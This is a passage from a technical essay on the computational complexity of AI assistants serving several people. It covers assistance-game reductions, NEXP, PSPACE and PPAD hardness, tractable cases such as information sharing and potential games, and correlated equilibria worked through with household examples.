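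Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the one-human game to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ the set of types. Its coordinator sees everything except the person's type. At each step it chooses an action for the assistant and a prescription for the person, observes the person's action, and updates its belief about their type. If the prescription is "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" and the person takes out bread, the coordinator knows that they want a sandwich. Under the prescription "bread either way", the same action would not help it tell which meal they want.

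Some optimal pair of policies therefore uses only the current state, the assistant's belief and, for the person, their own type, so neither the person nor the assistant has to remember the whole history. In a general Dec-POMDP, by contrast, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include every agent's history of observations.

The reduction enlarges the set of actions, because the coordinator chooses among whole prescriptions. If A_H is the set of the person's actions and A_R the set of the assistant's, the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| actions. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three actions, which are to prepare either ingredient or nothing. The coordinator then has 9 × 3 = 27 actions with two recipes and 2,187 with six.

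Malik and colleagues removed this exponential factor by changing the Bellman update, the step in which a planner works backwards and computes a plan's value from the values of the plans that may follow it. A plan σ for the assistant has two parts: an action a_R to take now, and a rule v that gives the next plan after each action the person might take. Once the planner has fixed σ, the person's best action for a sandwich no longer depends on what they would have done for soup. The planner can therefore find the best action for each type separately. In a state s, which here includes the person's type, the value of the plan is

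α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

Here R is the reward, γ the discount factor and T the probability of moving to state s′. The last term is the value in s′ of the plan that v gives after the person's action a_H. With three actions and 20 types, the planner compares 60 combinations of type and action in each world state, instead of about 3.5 billion prescriptions. Malik and colleagues proved that the new update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|.

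The new update was much faster than the standard one on the cooking game. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard update took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 394.5 and 0.11 seconds, a speed-up of about 3,500 times. From four recipes on, the standard update ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the standard update did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

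Another source of exponential growth remains, because the assistant's plan must cover every sequence of actions the person might take. If both players have three actions, the definition of a plan gives 3 plans of one step, 81 of two steps and about 1.6 million of three steps, before the planner discards the inferior ones. With four actions each, there are about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. This growth fits Malik and colleagues' finding that running time grew much faster with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes.

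An optimal joint policy is also a plan for the person, who may not follow it. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person followed the joint policy, and about 70% of the time when the person chose rationally but as if alone. The new update can partly allow for this because it also works with a model of a fallible person whose chance of taking each action depends on the action's value.

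### Several people with one goal

Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues proved in 2013 that a coordinator who sees only the information that all team members share can match the best decentralised plan by giving each member a prescription. Garrido-Merchán restates this theorem.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both want the highest total welfare, that everyone sees all states and actions, and that only their fixed types are private. The theorem turns this MPAG into a POMDP with |S| · |Θ₁| · |Θ₂| hidden states, where Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the two sets of types. With three actions and four types, each person has 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions, and the pair has 81² = 6,561. With 20 types, each person has about 3.5 billion, and the pair has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. At every step, the coordinator must choose a pair of prescriptions and an action for the assistant.

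There are too many prescriptions to list, but that does not make the problem NEXP-hard. As in an ordinary POMDP, a planner can work through the options one at a time and reuse the memory. If the number of steps in the game is at most the length of its description, the whole calculation needs only polynomial memory. By this derivation, the shared-goal MPAG with fixed types is in PSPACE. It could be NEXP-hard only if PSPACE and NEXP were equal, which few theorists expect.

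Malik and colleagues' shortcut does not fully extend to two people. Even when the planner has fixed the assistant's plan, Ana's best action for each of her types depends on what Ben does for each of his. A small version of the tile interrogation shows that choosing these actions can be hard even in a single step. Each person's type is a random node in a network. Ana and Ben each name a node and one of three colours, while the assistant does nothing. Each loses a point for naming a node other than their own. Both lose a point if they give the same node different colours or give two linked nodes the same colour. They can be sure of losing nothing exactly when the network has a valid three-colouring, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. So two people with a shared goal and fixed types can face a hard planning problem, although it is far below NEXP.

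### Private information that grows

Fixed types keep the number of prescriptions per step constant. With two actions and two types, a person has four at every step. The number grows when private observations arrive over time. For an agent with two actions and two possible observations, Garrido-Merchán counts 2^((4^*h* − 1)/3) policies over *h* steps, which is about 2 million for three steps and about 10^105,217 for ten.

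Many of those policies produce the same behaviour, because an agent that knows its own policy can work out its past actions from its past observations. The formula in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts only histories of observations, which gives 128 policies for three steps and about 10^308 for ten. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies for three steps and about 10^616 for ten.

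The tiling games are hard because the planner has to settle both agents' choices together. A large number of policies alone does not prove hardness, since a single agent in a POMDP has just as many.

Principals' private histories grow when they keep learning things that nobody else sees. During one day, for example, Ana might develop a sore throat and Ben might hear that a meeting will run late. Adding an idle assistant to a tiling game produces a game with such histories, so finding the best joint policy is NEXP-hard even though everyone shares a goal. A designer can make the problem easier by having the assistant pass such news on, and general POSGs also become easier under some forms of information sharing. But if the principals' information arrives separately and stays private, the NEXP result applies in full.

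### When the principals' goals differ

The coordinator is useful only if people carry out its prescriptions. A team member has no reason to refuse, since the plan maximises what they want. When goals differ, following a prescription can be against someone's own interest. If the plan for dinner is that both housemates report their preferences honestly, Ana gains by claiming to like only curry. The coordinator cannot detect the lie, because someone who really liked only curry would send the same report. It therefore wrongly concludes that she gets nothing from pizza.

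The modified Bellman update fails for a related reason. It uses one set of values for the person and the assistant, which is correct only when they share a reward. If the assistant commits to a plan while Ana and Ben pursue their own rewards, the two of them play a game against each other under that plan. Their replies have to form an equilibrium, so the prediction problem from the embedded matrix games returns.

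As Garrido-Merchán points out, the commonly cited NEXP-hardness of POSGs comes from the special case of shared rewards and concerns finding the joint policy that is best for the team. It does not measure the difficulty of finding an equilibrium among people who disagree. A coordinator for such people must also ensure that no person, whatever their type, gains by ignoring their prescription, which makes this a mechanism design problem.

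### Whether helping one person is already hard

Helping even one person can be hard in the worst case, so worst-case hardness alone is not a specific argument against assistants that serve several people. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved a hardness result for helping a single person with a fixed hidden goal. The person follows a known policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant sees the person's actions and the state of the world. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if the world is deterministic.

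The proof uses a game in which two sides take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The friendly side tries to make every clause of the formula true, and the hostile side tries to make at least one false. Deciding whether the friendly side can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the assistance version, the person's hidden goal is one clause, drawn at random. The person sets the hostile side's variables by coin toss, the assistant sets the friendly side's, and they score 1 if the hidden clause is true at the end. Any clause might be the goal and any sequence of tosses might occur, so the assistant can be sure of scoring 1 only if the friendly side has a winning strategy.

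Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL, but the theorem does not transfer directly, because a cooperative person would set the variables helpfully instead of at random. A small change to the construction, derived here and not part of Fern and colleagues' theorem, avoids this problem. The environment sets those variables at random, and the person has two actions, "wait" and "claim". The state shows only the latest variable and its value. Claiming ends the game and gives a reward of 1 if that value makes the person's clause true, and 0 otherwise. The person cannot tell the assistant which clause they hold, because their only other action besides waiting ends the game. Without discounting, an expected reward of 1 is again possible exactly when the friendly side can always win. Planning for one fully cooperative person is therefore PSPACE-hard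 too.

Some of the difficulty remains even when an approximate solution is enough. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game with one human, who alone sees a type in each round. The human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. With 20 types and three actions for each player, there are about 94 billion pairs of policies. They give polynomial-time learning algorithms whose average reward, over many rounds, approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that, even if one planner chooses both policies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.

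The 63% figure comes from submodularity, or diminishing returns. The assistant's policy fixes one response to each human action, which gives the human a menu of action–response pairs. Each type picks the best pair on the menu, and adding a pair helps less when the menu is already long. Efficient algorithms can reach 63% of the best value for problems of this form, but choosing the best menu is hard.

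Hard instances of this kind must lack clear, penalty-free signals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) regard exact planning for one person as intractable in general, even with the modified Bellman update. But if the person can signal every goal by a distinct action without penalty, their method finds an optimal pair of policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

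Fern and colleagues call their hard instances "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. They also study a model in which the assistant offers help before each of the person's actions, and the person accepts any offer that suits their goal. Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete in this model, but the assistant does well with the simple rule of offering the action that suits the most goals still consistent with what the person has done. Every rejected offer eliminates at least half of the remaining goals, so with 20 goals the person rejects at most four offers.

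The table gives the worst case for each version of the game. The first three rows assume that the number of steps is at most the length of the description.

| Players' rewards | Private information | What the planner looks for | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, shared with the assistant | One fixed type | Best joint policy | PSPACE-complete | Derived from Fern and colleagues' proof |
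| Several people, all shared | Fixed types | Best joint policy | PSPACE-complete | Derived from the one-person case and the coordinator theorem |
| Several people, all shared | Separate streams of observations | Best joint policy | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues' theorem, with an idle assistant added |
| Several people, each with their own | None needed | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Derived from the theorem on matrix games |

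The pessimist's argument, if applied to the first row, would show that nobody can build a principled assistant even for one person. Some pessimists may accept that, but then they have no special objection to serving several people. Anyone who rejects it has to allow that a design can be principled without being optimal in every game. Such a design might offer, for example, the limit on rejected offers or the 63% guarantee. AssistanceZero, a trained assistant for one person, does well in tests without any comparable guarantee.

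The same standard makes sense for several people who share a goal, because they still have a best joint policy to measure a shortfall against. When their goals conflict, the designer must first decide what to guarantee, such as a level of welfare given how people actually behave or a limit on what anyone can gain by misreporting.

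## Proofs that restricted settings are easier

One reply to pessimism about worst-case complexity is that real games have structure, and theorists have proved that several kinds of structure make planning easier. Each proof covers only games that meet its conditions, so the reply applies to an actual assistant only to the extent that the assistant's situation meets them. A small household calendar can serve as a test case.

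### A car, two people and five evenings

Ana and Ben share a car, and their assistant decides who gets it each evening from Monday to Friday. Each morning, a new errand that needs the car may appear on either person's list. It stays there until its owner has the car for an evening, and nobody has more than one errand at a time. The assistant gives the car to whoever asks for it, and tosses a coin if both do.

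| | Sees | Does | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own list and the calendar | Asks for the car, or doesn't | An evening with the car, worth 3 with an errand and 1 without; a Friday dinner, worth 2, which needs both lists to be empty |
| Ben | His own list and the calendar | The same | The same for himself |
| Assistant | Both lists, the requests and the calendar | Assigns the car and chooses what to post on the calendar | The highest total for the two of them |

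Everybody knows the rule and these values. Since Ana gains a little from the car even without an errand, she may ask for it when Ben needs it more.

This is a POSG because the two people have separate rewards and each receives private information over time. The game is already large. Each morning Ana knows whether she has an errand and, from Tuesday on, who had the car the night before. Over the week she could face any of 1,368 histories, so she has 2^1,368 possible policies, or about 10^412.

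### Sharing what people know

If the assistant posts both lists on the calendar every evening, then on Tuesday morning Ana and Ben both know everything about Monday, and only Tuesday's news is private. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) call this pattern one-step delayed sharing and show how to plan with it.

Their planner separates the information that everyone has from the information that only one player has. It starts with the last day and sets up a small game for each possible state of the common information. In each game, every player chooses a prescription, such as "ask only if you have an errand". The planner finds an equilibrium of each game and uses the resulting values to solve the day before.

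The calendar is especially easy to solve because once Ana and Ben know yesterday's lists and who had the car, earlier days don't matter. There are four combinations of lists and three possible entries for the car, so the planner solves 12 small games for each day from Tuesday to Friday and one for Monday, or 49 in total. In each game, Ana and Ben have at most four deterministic prescriptions apiece. With ten possible pieces of news and three actions, a person would have 59,049 prescriptions, but Liu and Zhang show that the planner need not list them. Each player's payoff is linear in their own prescription, so the algorithm can work with 30 probabilities, one for each pairing of news and action.

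Planning backwards in this way requires that, given the common information, beliefs about everything still hidden do not depend on the strategies the players have been following. The calendar meets this condition, because a new errand is equally likely however yesterday's lists came about. The condition would fail if Ana's value for the car were a private type. Ben could infer a strong need from her request if she asks only when desperate, but not if she asks every day, so his beliefs would depend on her strategy. The theorems therefore do not cover an assistant that learns lasting private preferences from behaviour, which is the usual task in an MPAG. They help when the private information changes and soon becomes common knowledge.

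Most games also lack the calendar's short memory. If the players' observations leave the state uncertain even when combined, old evidence keeps some of its value and the common history grows exponentially. Liu and Zhang keep only the last few steps of it. Discarding the rest does little harm if observations are informative enough, a condition called γ-observability. Let *b* and *b*′ be two beliefs about the state, and let *O*ᵀ*b* and *O*ᵀ*b*′ be the probabilities they give to each possible observation. The condition is

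‖*O*ᵀ*b* − *O*ᵀ*b*′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖*b* − *b*′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) Beliefs that differ must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that picks the right one of two rooms 85% of the time has γ = 0.7, and a sensor that guesses has γ = 0. The condition applies to everybody's observations taken together, so Ana may know very little as long as somebody else knows the rest.

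Under this condition, new observations quickly wash out a mistaken starting belief. The planner can pretend that it knew nothing a few steps ago and update from there. For a game with *S* states and *H* steps, it finds an equilibrium with error ε in time of about

(*AO*)^(*C* γ⁻⁴ log(*SH*/ε))

where *A* and *O* are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations and *C* is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial. It is a great improvement on exponential time, but the exponent is sensitive to the quality of the information. The factor γ⁻⁴ is about 4 when γ = 0.7 and 10,000 when γ = 0.1. The number of joint actions also multiplies with every extra person. The bound is good news for a few people with reliable information, and not much use for forty people who send vague messages.

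The method finds a Nash equilibrium only if the players share a reward or there are two players with exactly opposed rewards. Otherwise it finds a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. This restriction is mild for an assistant, which can supply the randomness that correlation needs. Liu and Zhang also give an algorithm that learns the game from experience, with quasi-polynomial bounds on both time and data. The planning result alone doesn't guarantee this because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, a reduction that works for planning with a known model may be unusable for learning.

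The same bounds hold for four other patterns of sharing. In one, everybody sees everything immediately. In another, Ben sees Ana's news immediately and she sees his a step later. The other two allow a longer fixed delay, but only if one player or nobody controls how the state changes. A calendar that posted the lists three days late would fit neither of those two, since both Ana and Ben affect which errands get done.

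Neither sharing nor observability is enough on its own to make planning easier. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a single agent. If we add a second player who has only one possible action, and the two share everything they see, the first player still faces the original POMDP, so sharing does not help if nobody has good information. If the second player instead sees the whole state but reveals nothing, the joint observations are perfect (γ = 1), but the first player's problem is no easier.

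Finding a team's best joint plan is NP-hard even with one-step sharing and γ = 1, because the players must still choose compatible actions based on each day's private news, as in the three-colouring game. Liu and Zhang remove this difficulty by adding further conditions. One is nested information, which means the players can be ranked so that each knows everything known by those below them. The planner can then settle the players' choices in order. A parent and child would meet this condition if the parent could see both their timetables, but two adults with separate inboxes would not.

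### Separate lives, shared reward

Another restriction keeps people's information private but limits how they affect one another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) divides the state into one part for each agent. Transitions are independent if only an agent's own actions affect its part, and observations are independent if what an agent sees depends only on its own part and actions. The reward may still depend on all the agents. If the combined observations also reveal the whole state, finding the best joint policy is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete.

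The complexity drops because each agent has less to remember. In the general case, Ana's past observations contain clues about what Ben has seen and done. With independent transitions and observations, they contain no such clues, so she needs to know only her own part of the state and the time. A proposed joint policy is then a set of short tables, which a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the best set is still hard because the reward is shared, so the best table for Ana depends on Ben's.

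The calendar fails this test because Ana can't do her errand if Ben has the car that evening. With two cars it would pass. Only the Friday dinner would connect them, and Ana's policy would need ten entries, two for each day, one with an errand and one without. That gives 1,024 possible policies, compared with about 4.6 × 10^18 if her policy had to depend on her whole history of errands. The theorem also assumes a team, so Ana and Ben would both have to care about the total.

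But with two cars, the assistant would have nothing to allocate. This is a general weakness of the restriction as a defence of shared assistants. An assistant that books, buys or cancels things for Ana changes her part of the state, which violates independence if the assistant counts as a separate agent. The restriction better describes two people who each have their own helper, tell that helper everything, and occasionally need to coordinate.

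Goldman and Zilberstein exclude features that everyone can see and nobody controls, such as the weather, and leave open how they affect complexity. Such features can make memory useful again. If Ben took the train on Monday because it rained, Ana must remember the rain to work out on Tuesday where he is.

Some of these problems are easier still when the agents have a goal. In a goal-oriented problem, every action has a cost and the agents earn a reward for being in a goal state at the end. Suppose Ana and Ben, with a car each, care only about reaching Friday's dinner with empty lists, and every action has the same cost until they are ready. Each of them should then maximise their own chance of being ready, which is an ordinary MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it has a polynomial-time algorithm and is among the hardest problems that have one.

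If dinner could be on Thursday or Friday, the same approach works only when neither person would ever gain by switching evenings midway. Ana might fall behind on Wednesday and prefer Friday, while Ben, who doesn't know this, still plans for Thursday. The planner has to rule out such cases before it can treat each evening as a separate problem and pick the better one.

Without independence, restricting the problem to agents with goals does not make it easier. The tiling game becomes goal-oriented if agents move to a goal state only when they pass the interrogation, and it is exactly as hard as before. A clear objective such as "everyone home by seven" is therefore not enough to make a household assistant's problem easier.

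### Taking turns

The polynomial-time method for turn-based games with a last step works only if everyone can see the state. It would apply to the calendar if both lists were public and Ana and Ben took turns deciding who had the car. Jin and colleagues extend the method to games without a last step, if the discount factor is not too close to 1 and policies may change with time.

Finding equilibria in stationary policies remains PPAD-hard unless rewards are very restricted. Jin and colleagues found a polynomial-time case in which each player receives rewards at only one state, which that player controls, and the rewards have a consistent sign. Five coworkers who share a parking permit could fit this description if each gains only on the days they hold the permit, when they park and choose who gets it next. A stationary policy here is a choice of whom to pass the permit to. The coworkers can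 find an approximate equilibrium by repeatedly letting one person change their policy whenever that person would gain enough from doing so.

If Ana also benefits when Ben has the permit, because he gives her a lift, the result does not apply. The problem is PPAD-hard even when each player has rewards at only four states, so the gap between the easy case and the hard one is narrow.

### Potential games and pairwise conflict

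This process of improvement succeeds because the game is closely related to a potential game, an idea Monderer and Shapley developed in 1996. A potential is a single function of everybody's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action.

Suppose six colleagues each book a quiet room for the morning or the afternoon, and each loses one point for every person in the room, including themselves. If five choose the morning, a person who moves to the afternoon cuts their loss from 5 to 2. A second person can then cut theirs from 4 to 3, after which nobody gains by moving. The potential, written as a loss, is the sum of 1 + 2 + … + *k* for each session, where *k* is the number of people in that session. It falls from 16 to 13 and then to 12, matching the movers' gains of 3 and 1. The game would still have a potential if individuals preferred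 mornings or afternoons, because each person's preference adds a separate term.

The potential cannot keep improving for ever, so the moves must end in an equilibrium. If people move only when they gain at least ε, the number of moves is at most the potential's range divided by ε. An assistant that suggests one beneficial swap at a time will therefore reach a nearly stable timetable fairly quickly, though not always the one with the highest welfare. Reaching an exact equilibrium can take much longer. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar studied games where people's payoffs depend on how many others choose the same resources. They proved in 2004 that finding an equilibrium in which nobody randomises is complete for PLS, the class of problems that local improvement solves.

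The guarantee also weakens when today's bookings affect tomorrow's. Leonardos and colleagues showed in 2022 that a stochastic game can lack a potential function even if the game in every state has one.

If Ana wants the same session as Ben and he wants to avoid her, no potential can exist, because one of them always gains by moving. But if her gain is always his loss, their game is pairwise zero-sum. In such a game, each player plays a two-player game against each of the others, using the same strategy in all of them, and the payoffs in each two-player game add up to zero. Cai, Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed in 2016 that a linear program can find a Nash equilibrium of these games in polynomial time. The program minimises the sum of what the players could earn with their best responses. That sum is never below zero, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

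The zero-sum result helps an assistant predict how people will compete, for example over places in a fixed queue. But it gives an assistant that maximises total welfare little to do, because the total is always zero. Offices also contain people who like working together. Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when some pairs have opposed interests and others have identical ones. The problem is easier when every pair is of the same kind, but an office can contain both. For example, Ana may want to sit near Ben, who wants to avoid her, while Ben and Carla want to sit together.

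### Small departures from the right structure

Results that make team problems easier are also fragile. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein gradually relax the independence conditions and show that the worst case soon returns to NEXP. The table covers teams whose combined observations reveal the state, and it draws on their results and those of Goldman and Zilberstein.

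| How the agents affect one another | Worst case for the best joint policy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | P-complete |
| Only through the reward | NP-complete |
| Only through one shared goal, with equal action costs | P-complete |
| Through transitions and observations, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |
| Through particular events, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete, but in NP if the number of dependencies is at most logarithmic in the number of states |
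| Only by changing which actions others can take | NEXP-complete |

The last row is a problem for the calendar example, because one person's use of a shared car changes which actions others can take. Many jobs for a shared assistant have this form, including bookings, budgets and access to equipment. Giving each person a separate reward does not help either, because the tiling proof still works if each agent's actions alter the situations in which the other earns rewards.

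The row on events suggests that limiting how often people's plans collide would be a partial remedy. Becker and colleagues, who introduced that model, gave a bound on running time that is doubly exponential in the number of interactions. As a rough guide, 2^(2^*k*) is 256 for three interactions and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. A household that let the car change hands once a week would have few interactions, however many errands it had. The designer can impose such a limit on a household that lacks one, just as the designer can have the assistant post lists every evening or make people take turns.

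Allen, Petrik and Zilberstein bound difficulty by the type and number of interactions in *Interaction Structure and Dimensionality Reduction in Decentralized MDPs*. They also remark that theorists know less about how hard particular instances are. Smoothed analysis, which studies inputs after small random changes, is one attempt to learn more about this.

### An assistant that keeps confidences

The calendar was easy to plan for because the assistant posted everyone's errands. Ana may not want hers posted, for instance if it is a hospital appointment. Once the assistant stops posting, the 12 situations on Friday morning are replaced by 1,080 possible histories for each person. The confidential assistant also resembles the silent player in Liu and Zhang's hardness proof, who sees the whole state and reveals none of it. Unlike that player, a real assistant can act on what it knows.

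Goldman and Zilberstein show that adding messages that reduce the team's reward does not change the worst-case complexity class of a team's problem, since the penalty may be so large that nobody sends any. If messages carry no penalty and reveal the whole state, the problem becomes an MDP over joint actions, which is P-complete. An assistant can make messages take almost no money or effort, but it cannot remove the harm of exposing something private.

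The assistant can often post less, because the planner needs only the facts that affect what happens next and what people gain. For example, the calendar can show that Ana needs the car without giving the reason. This protects her privacy completely only if the reason is irrelevant to the plan. If she needs treatment every Tuesday, the reason predicts future errands, and the planner does worse without it.

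The posts also have to be true. In Liu and Zhang's model, sharing transmits the observations themselves, so nobody can alter them. If Ana types in her own errands, she can invent one to get the car. Linking the calendar to records she cannot edit would prevent this but reduce her privacy further. Without that link, the rules have to give her a reason to be honest.

A third option is to plan with both lists and tell each person only whether to ask for the car. Nobody's errands would then appear on the calendar. But Ana would need a reason to follow the advice, and the advice itself can reveal information. If the assistant suggests that she not ask, she may guess that Ben has an errand.

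## Proofs that other solution concepts are easier

The assistant made the car calendar easy to plan for by changing what people knew. A designer can also keep the game unchanged and aim for a solution other than an exact Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the living room every evening, and each can yield or insist. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
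|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both housemates yield, they share the room, and if both insist, they quarrel. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one housemate insists and the other yields. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3, so the other expects 14/3, or about 4.67, from either action. Both yielding would be best for the pair but is not an equilibrium, because either housemate could gain 1 by insisting.

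### Approximate Nash equilibria

In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The living-room payoffs span 7 points, so a gain of 1 point counts as 1/7, or about 0.14. Both housemates yielding is therefore a 1/7-approximate equilibrium, and it gives the pair a higher total payoff than any exact equilibrium.

*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a short algorithm from the 2000s that guarantees an error of at most 0.5 in any two-player game. It starts with any strategy for Ana, finds Ben's best reply, and then finds Ana's best reply to that. Ben plays his reply, and Ana plays her starting strategy half the time and her own reply the other half. Half of Ana's play is a best reply to Ben, so she can gain at most 0.5 by changing. Ben's strategy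 is a best reply to Ana's starting strategy, which she plays half the time, so he can also gain at most 0.5.

Better algorithms reduced the error to 0.3393 in the late 2000s, and to 1/3 fifteen years later. These algorithms repeatedly adjust both strategies to shrink the larger of the two players' possible gains. When no small adjustment helps, they combine the strategies found at that point into a final answer. In October 2026 Li and Li reached about 0.30954 with a new way of combining those strategies. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

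The guarantees get weaker as players are added. For three players, the best known error is 0.5, on a scale where an error of 1 would allow any behaviour. A language model found the algorithm that achieves this by using LegoNE, a system presented in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2025). LegoNE translates a proposed algorithm into an optimisation problem whose solution proves a bound on the algorithm's error. A standard construction turns a guarantee of α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more, which gives 0.67 for four players, 0.75 for five and 0.89 for ten.

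Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that this decline is probably unavoidable. If the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD is true, then for every fixed error below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. The result holds even if only a fixed fraction of the players, which can be less than half, must be unable to gain more than that error by changing strategy.

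Deng and colleagues' proof turns a game into a larger one whose average payoff is always low. If a set of strategies for the larger game did not yield an approximate equilibrium of the original, every player could gain almost 1 by deviating. Even a very loose approximate equilibrium of the larger game therefore yields a much more accurate one for the original, and Rubinstein's lower bound applies to finding the latter. They also explain why the refutation of the original exponential-time hypothesis does not undermine their result. The new algorithms for logical formulas reduce the exponent by only polylogarithmic factors, and the PPAD version of the hypothesis already allows for reductions of that size.

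Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with *N* actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log *N*)/ε² of those actions. An algorithm can therefore find one by trying every small mixture, but halving the error multiplies the exponent of its running time by four. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* shows that essentially no faster method exists as the error shrinks, if PCP-for-PPAD and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD both hold.

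The polynomial-time guarantees are too weak to be much use to a designer. In the living-room game, an error of 0.31 would allow a solution in which Ana passes up more than 2 of the 7 points, and she would probably notice. A small error also doesn't imply good welfare, since the solution in which one housemate always insists has an error of zero and a total of only 9.

### Correlated equilibrium as a linear program

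A mediator is a trusted party that can hear reports from players and recommend actions to them. In the living-room game, recommendations are enough to do better than any Nash equilibrium. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant tells both housemates to yield, *b* that it tells only Ana to yield, *c* that it tells only Ben to yield, and *d* that it tells both to insist. Ana hears only her own recommendation. She has no reason to disobey if

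- 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, so that yielding is worthwhile when she hears "yield"
- 7*c* ≥ 6*c* + 2*d*, so that insisting is worthwhile when she hears "insist"

These simplify to *a* ≤ 2*b* and 2*d* ≤ *c*. Ben's constraints are the same with *b* and *c* swapped. The probabilities must also add up to 1, and the assistant chooses them to maximise the total, 12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c*.

Adding Ana's and Ben's constraints on yielding gives *a* ≤ *b* + *c*, so the probability *a* that the assistant tells both to yield is at most 1/2. The best solution is *a* = 1/2, *b* = *c* = 1/4 and *d* = 0. Each housemate's expected payoff is 6/2 + 2/4 + 7/4 = 5.25, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 4.5 if the assistant tosses a coin to decide who gets the room.

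If Ana hears "yield", there is a 2/3 chance that Ben has heard it too. Her expected payoff is 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 if she yields and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 if she insists, so she gains nothing by disobeying. If she hears "insist", she knows that Ben is yielding, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get only 6 by yielding. Because each player has only two actions, this game's coarse correlated equilibria are the same as its correlated equilibria.

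The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The constraints are linear because a correlated equilibrium treats the probability of each joint outcome as a single unknown. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of their separate probabilities, and the incentive constraints multiply unknowns together. With 1,000 actions each, Ana and Ben's program would have a million unknowns and about two million incentive constraints, which is large but polynomial in the size of the payoff table. An egalitarian designer could use the same method to maximise the payoff of the worst-off person.

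The housemates can do better still if neither will disobey for an expected gain of δ points or less. With this tolerance, the constraint on Ana becomes *a* − 2*b* ≤ δ, and each housemate can get 5.25 + 0.75δ. A tolerance of 0.2 raises the payoff to 5.4, and a tolerance of 1 allows both to yield every evening.

### Policies that change with time

In games that unfold over time, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, so allowing correlation is not enough to make the problem easy. If the policy can also depend on the step number, a planner can find an equilibrium efficiently by working backwards from the last step and solving one linear program for each state at each step.

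If a game has no last step, discounting makes it possible to impose one. Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the allowed error, and ignore what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 1%, that is about 46 steps. The resulting policy needs 46 tables where a stationary policy needs one, which is a small burden for an assistant that can track the step number.

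Computing such a policy is easy when the planner knows the game. Daskalakis and colleagues also show how players can learn one by playing, in polynomial time and with experience proportional to the number of players. Earlier methods for learning policies of this form needed experience exponential in that number. The players can run the algorithm separately if they share a source of random numbers, which an assistant could supply. The guarantee covers play from the game's normal starting point. A policy that is in equilibrium from every state is still easy to compute, but nobody can reliably learn one by playing, because learners may hardly ever visit some states.

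The assistant must also choose carefully when to reveal its recommendations. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an example that fits an evening out. Ana can stay at home, which is worth 1.25 to her, or meet Ben. If they meet, a concert is worth 2 to her and 1 to Ben, a film is worth 1 to her and 2 to Ben, and choosing different events is worth nothing to either. The assistant plans to toss a coin to choose between the concert and the film. Going out is then worth 1.5 to Ana on average, so she should go. But if the assistant tosses the coin and sends her the complete plan before she decides whether to go out, she will stay at home whenever the plan includes the film.

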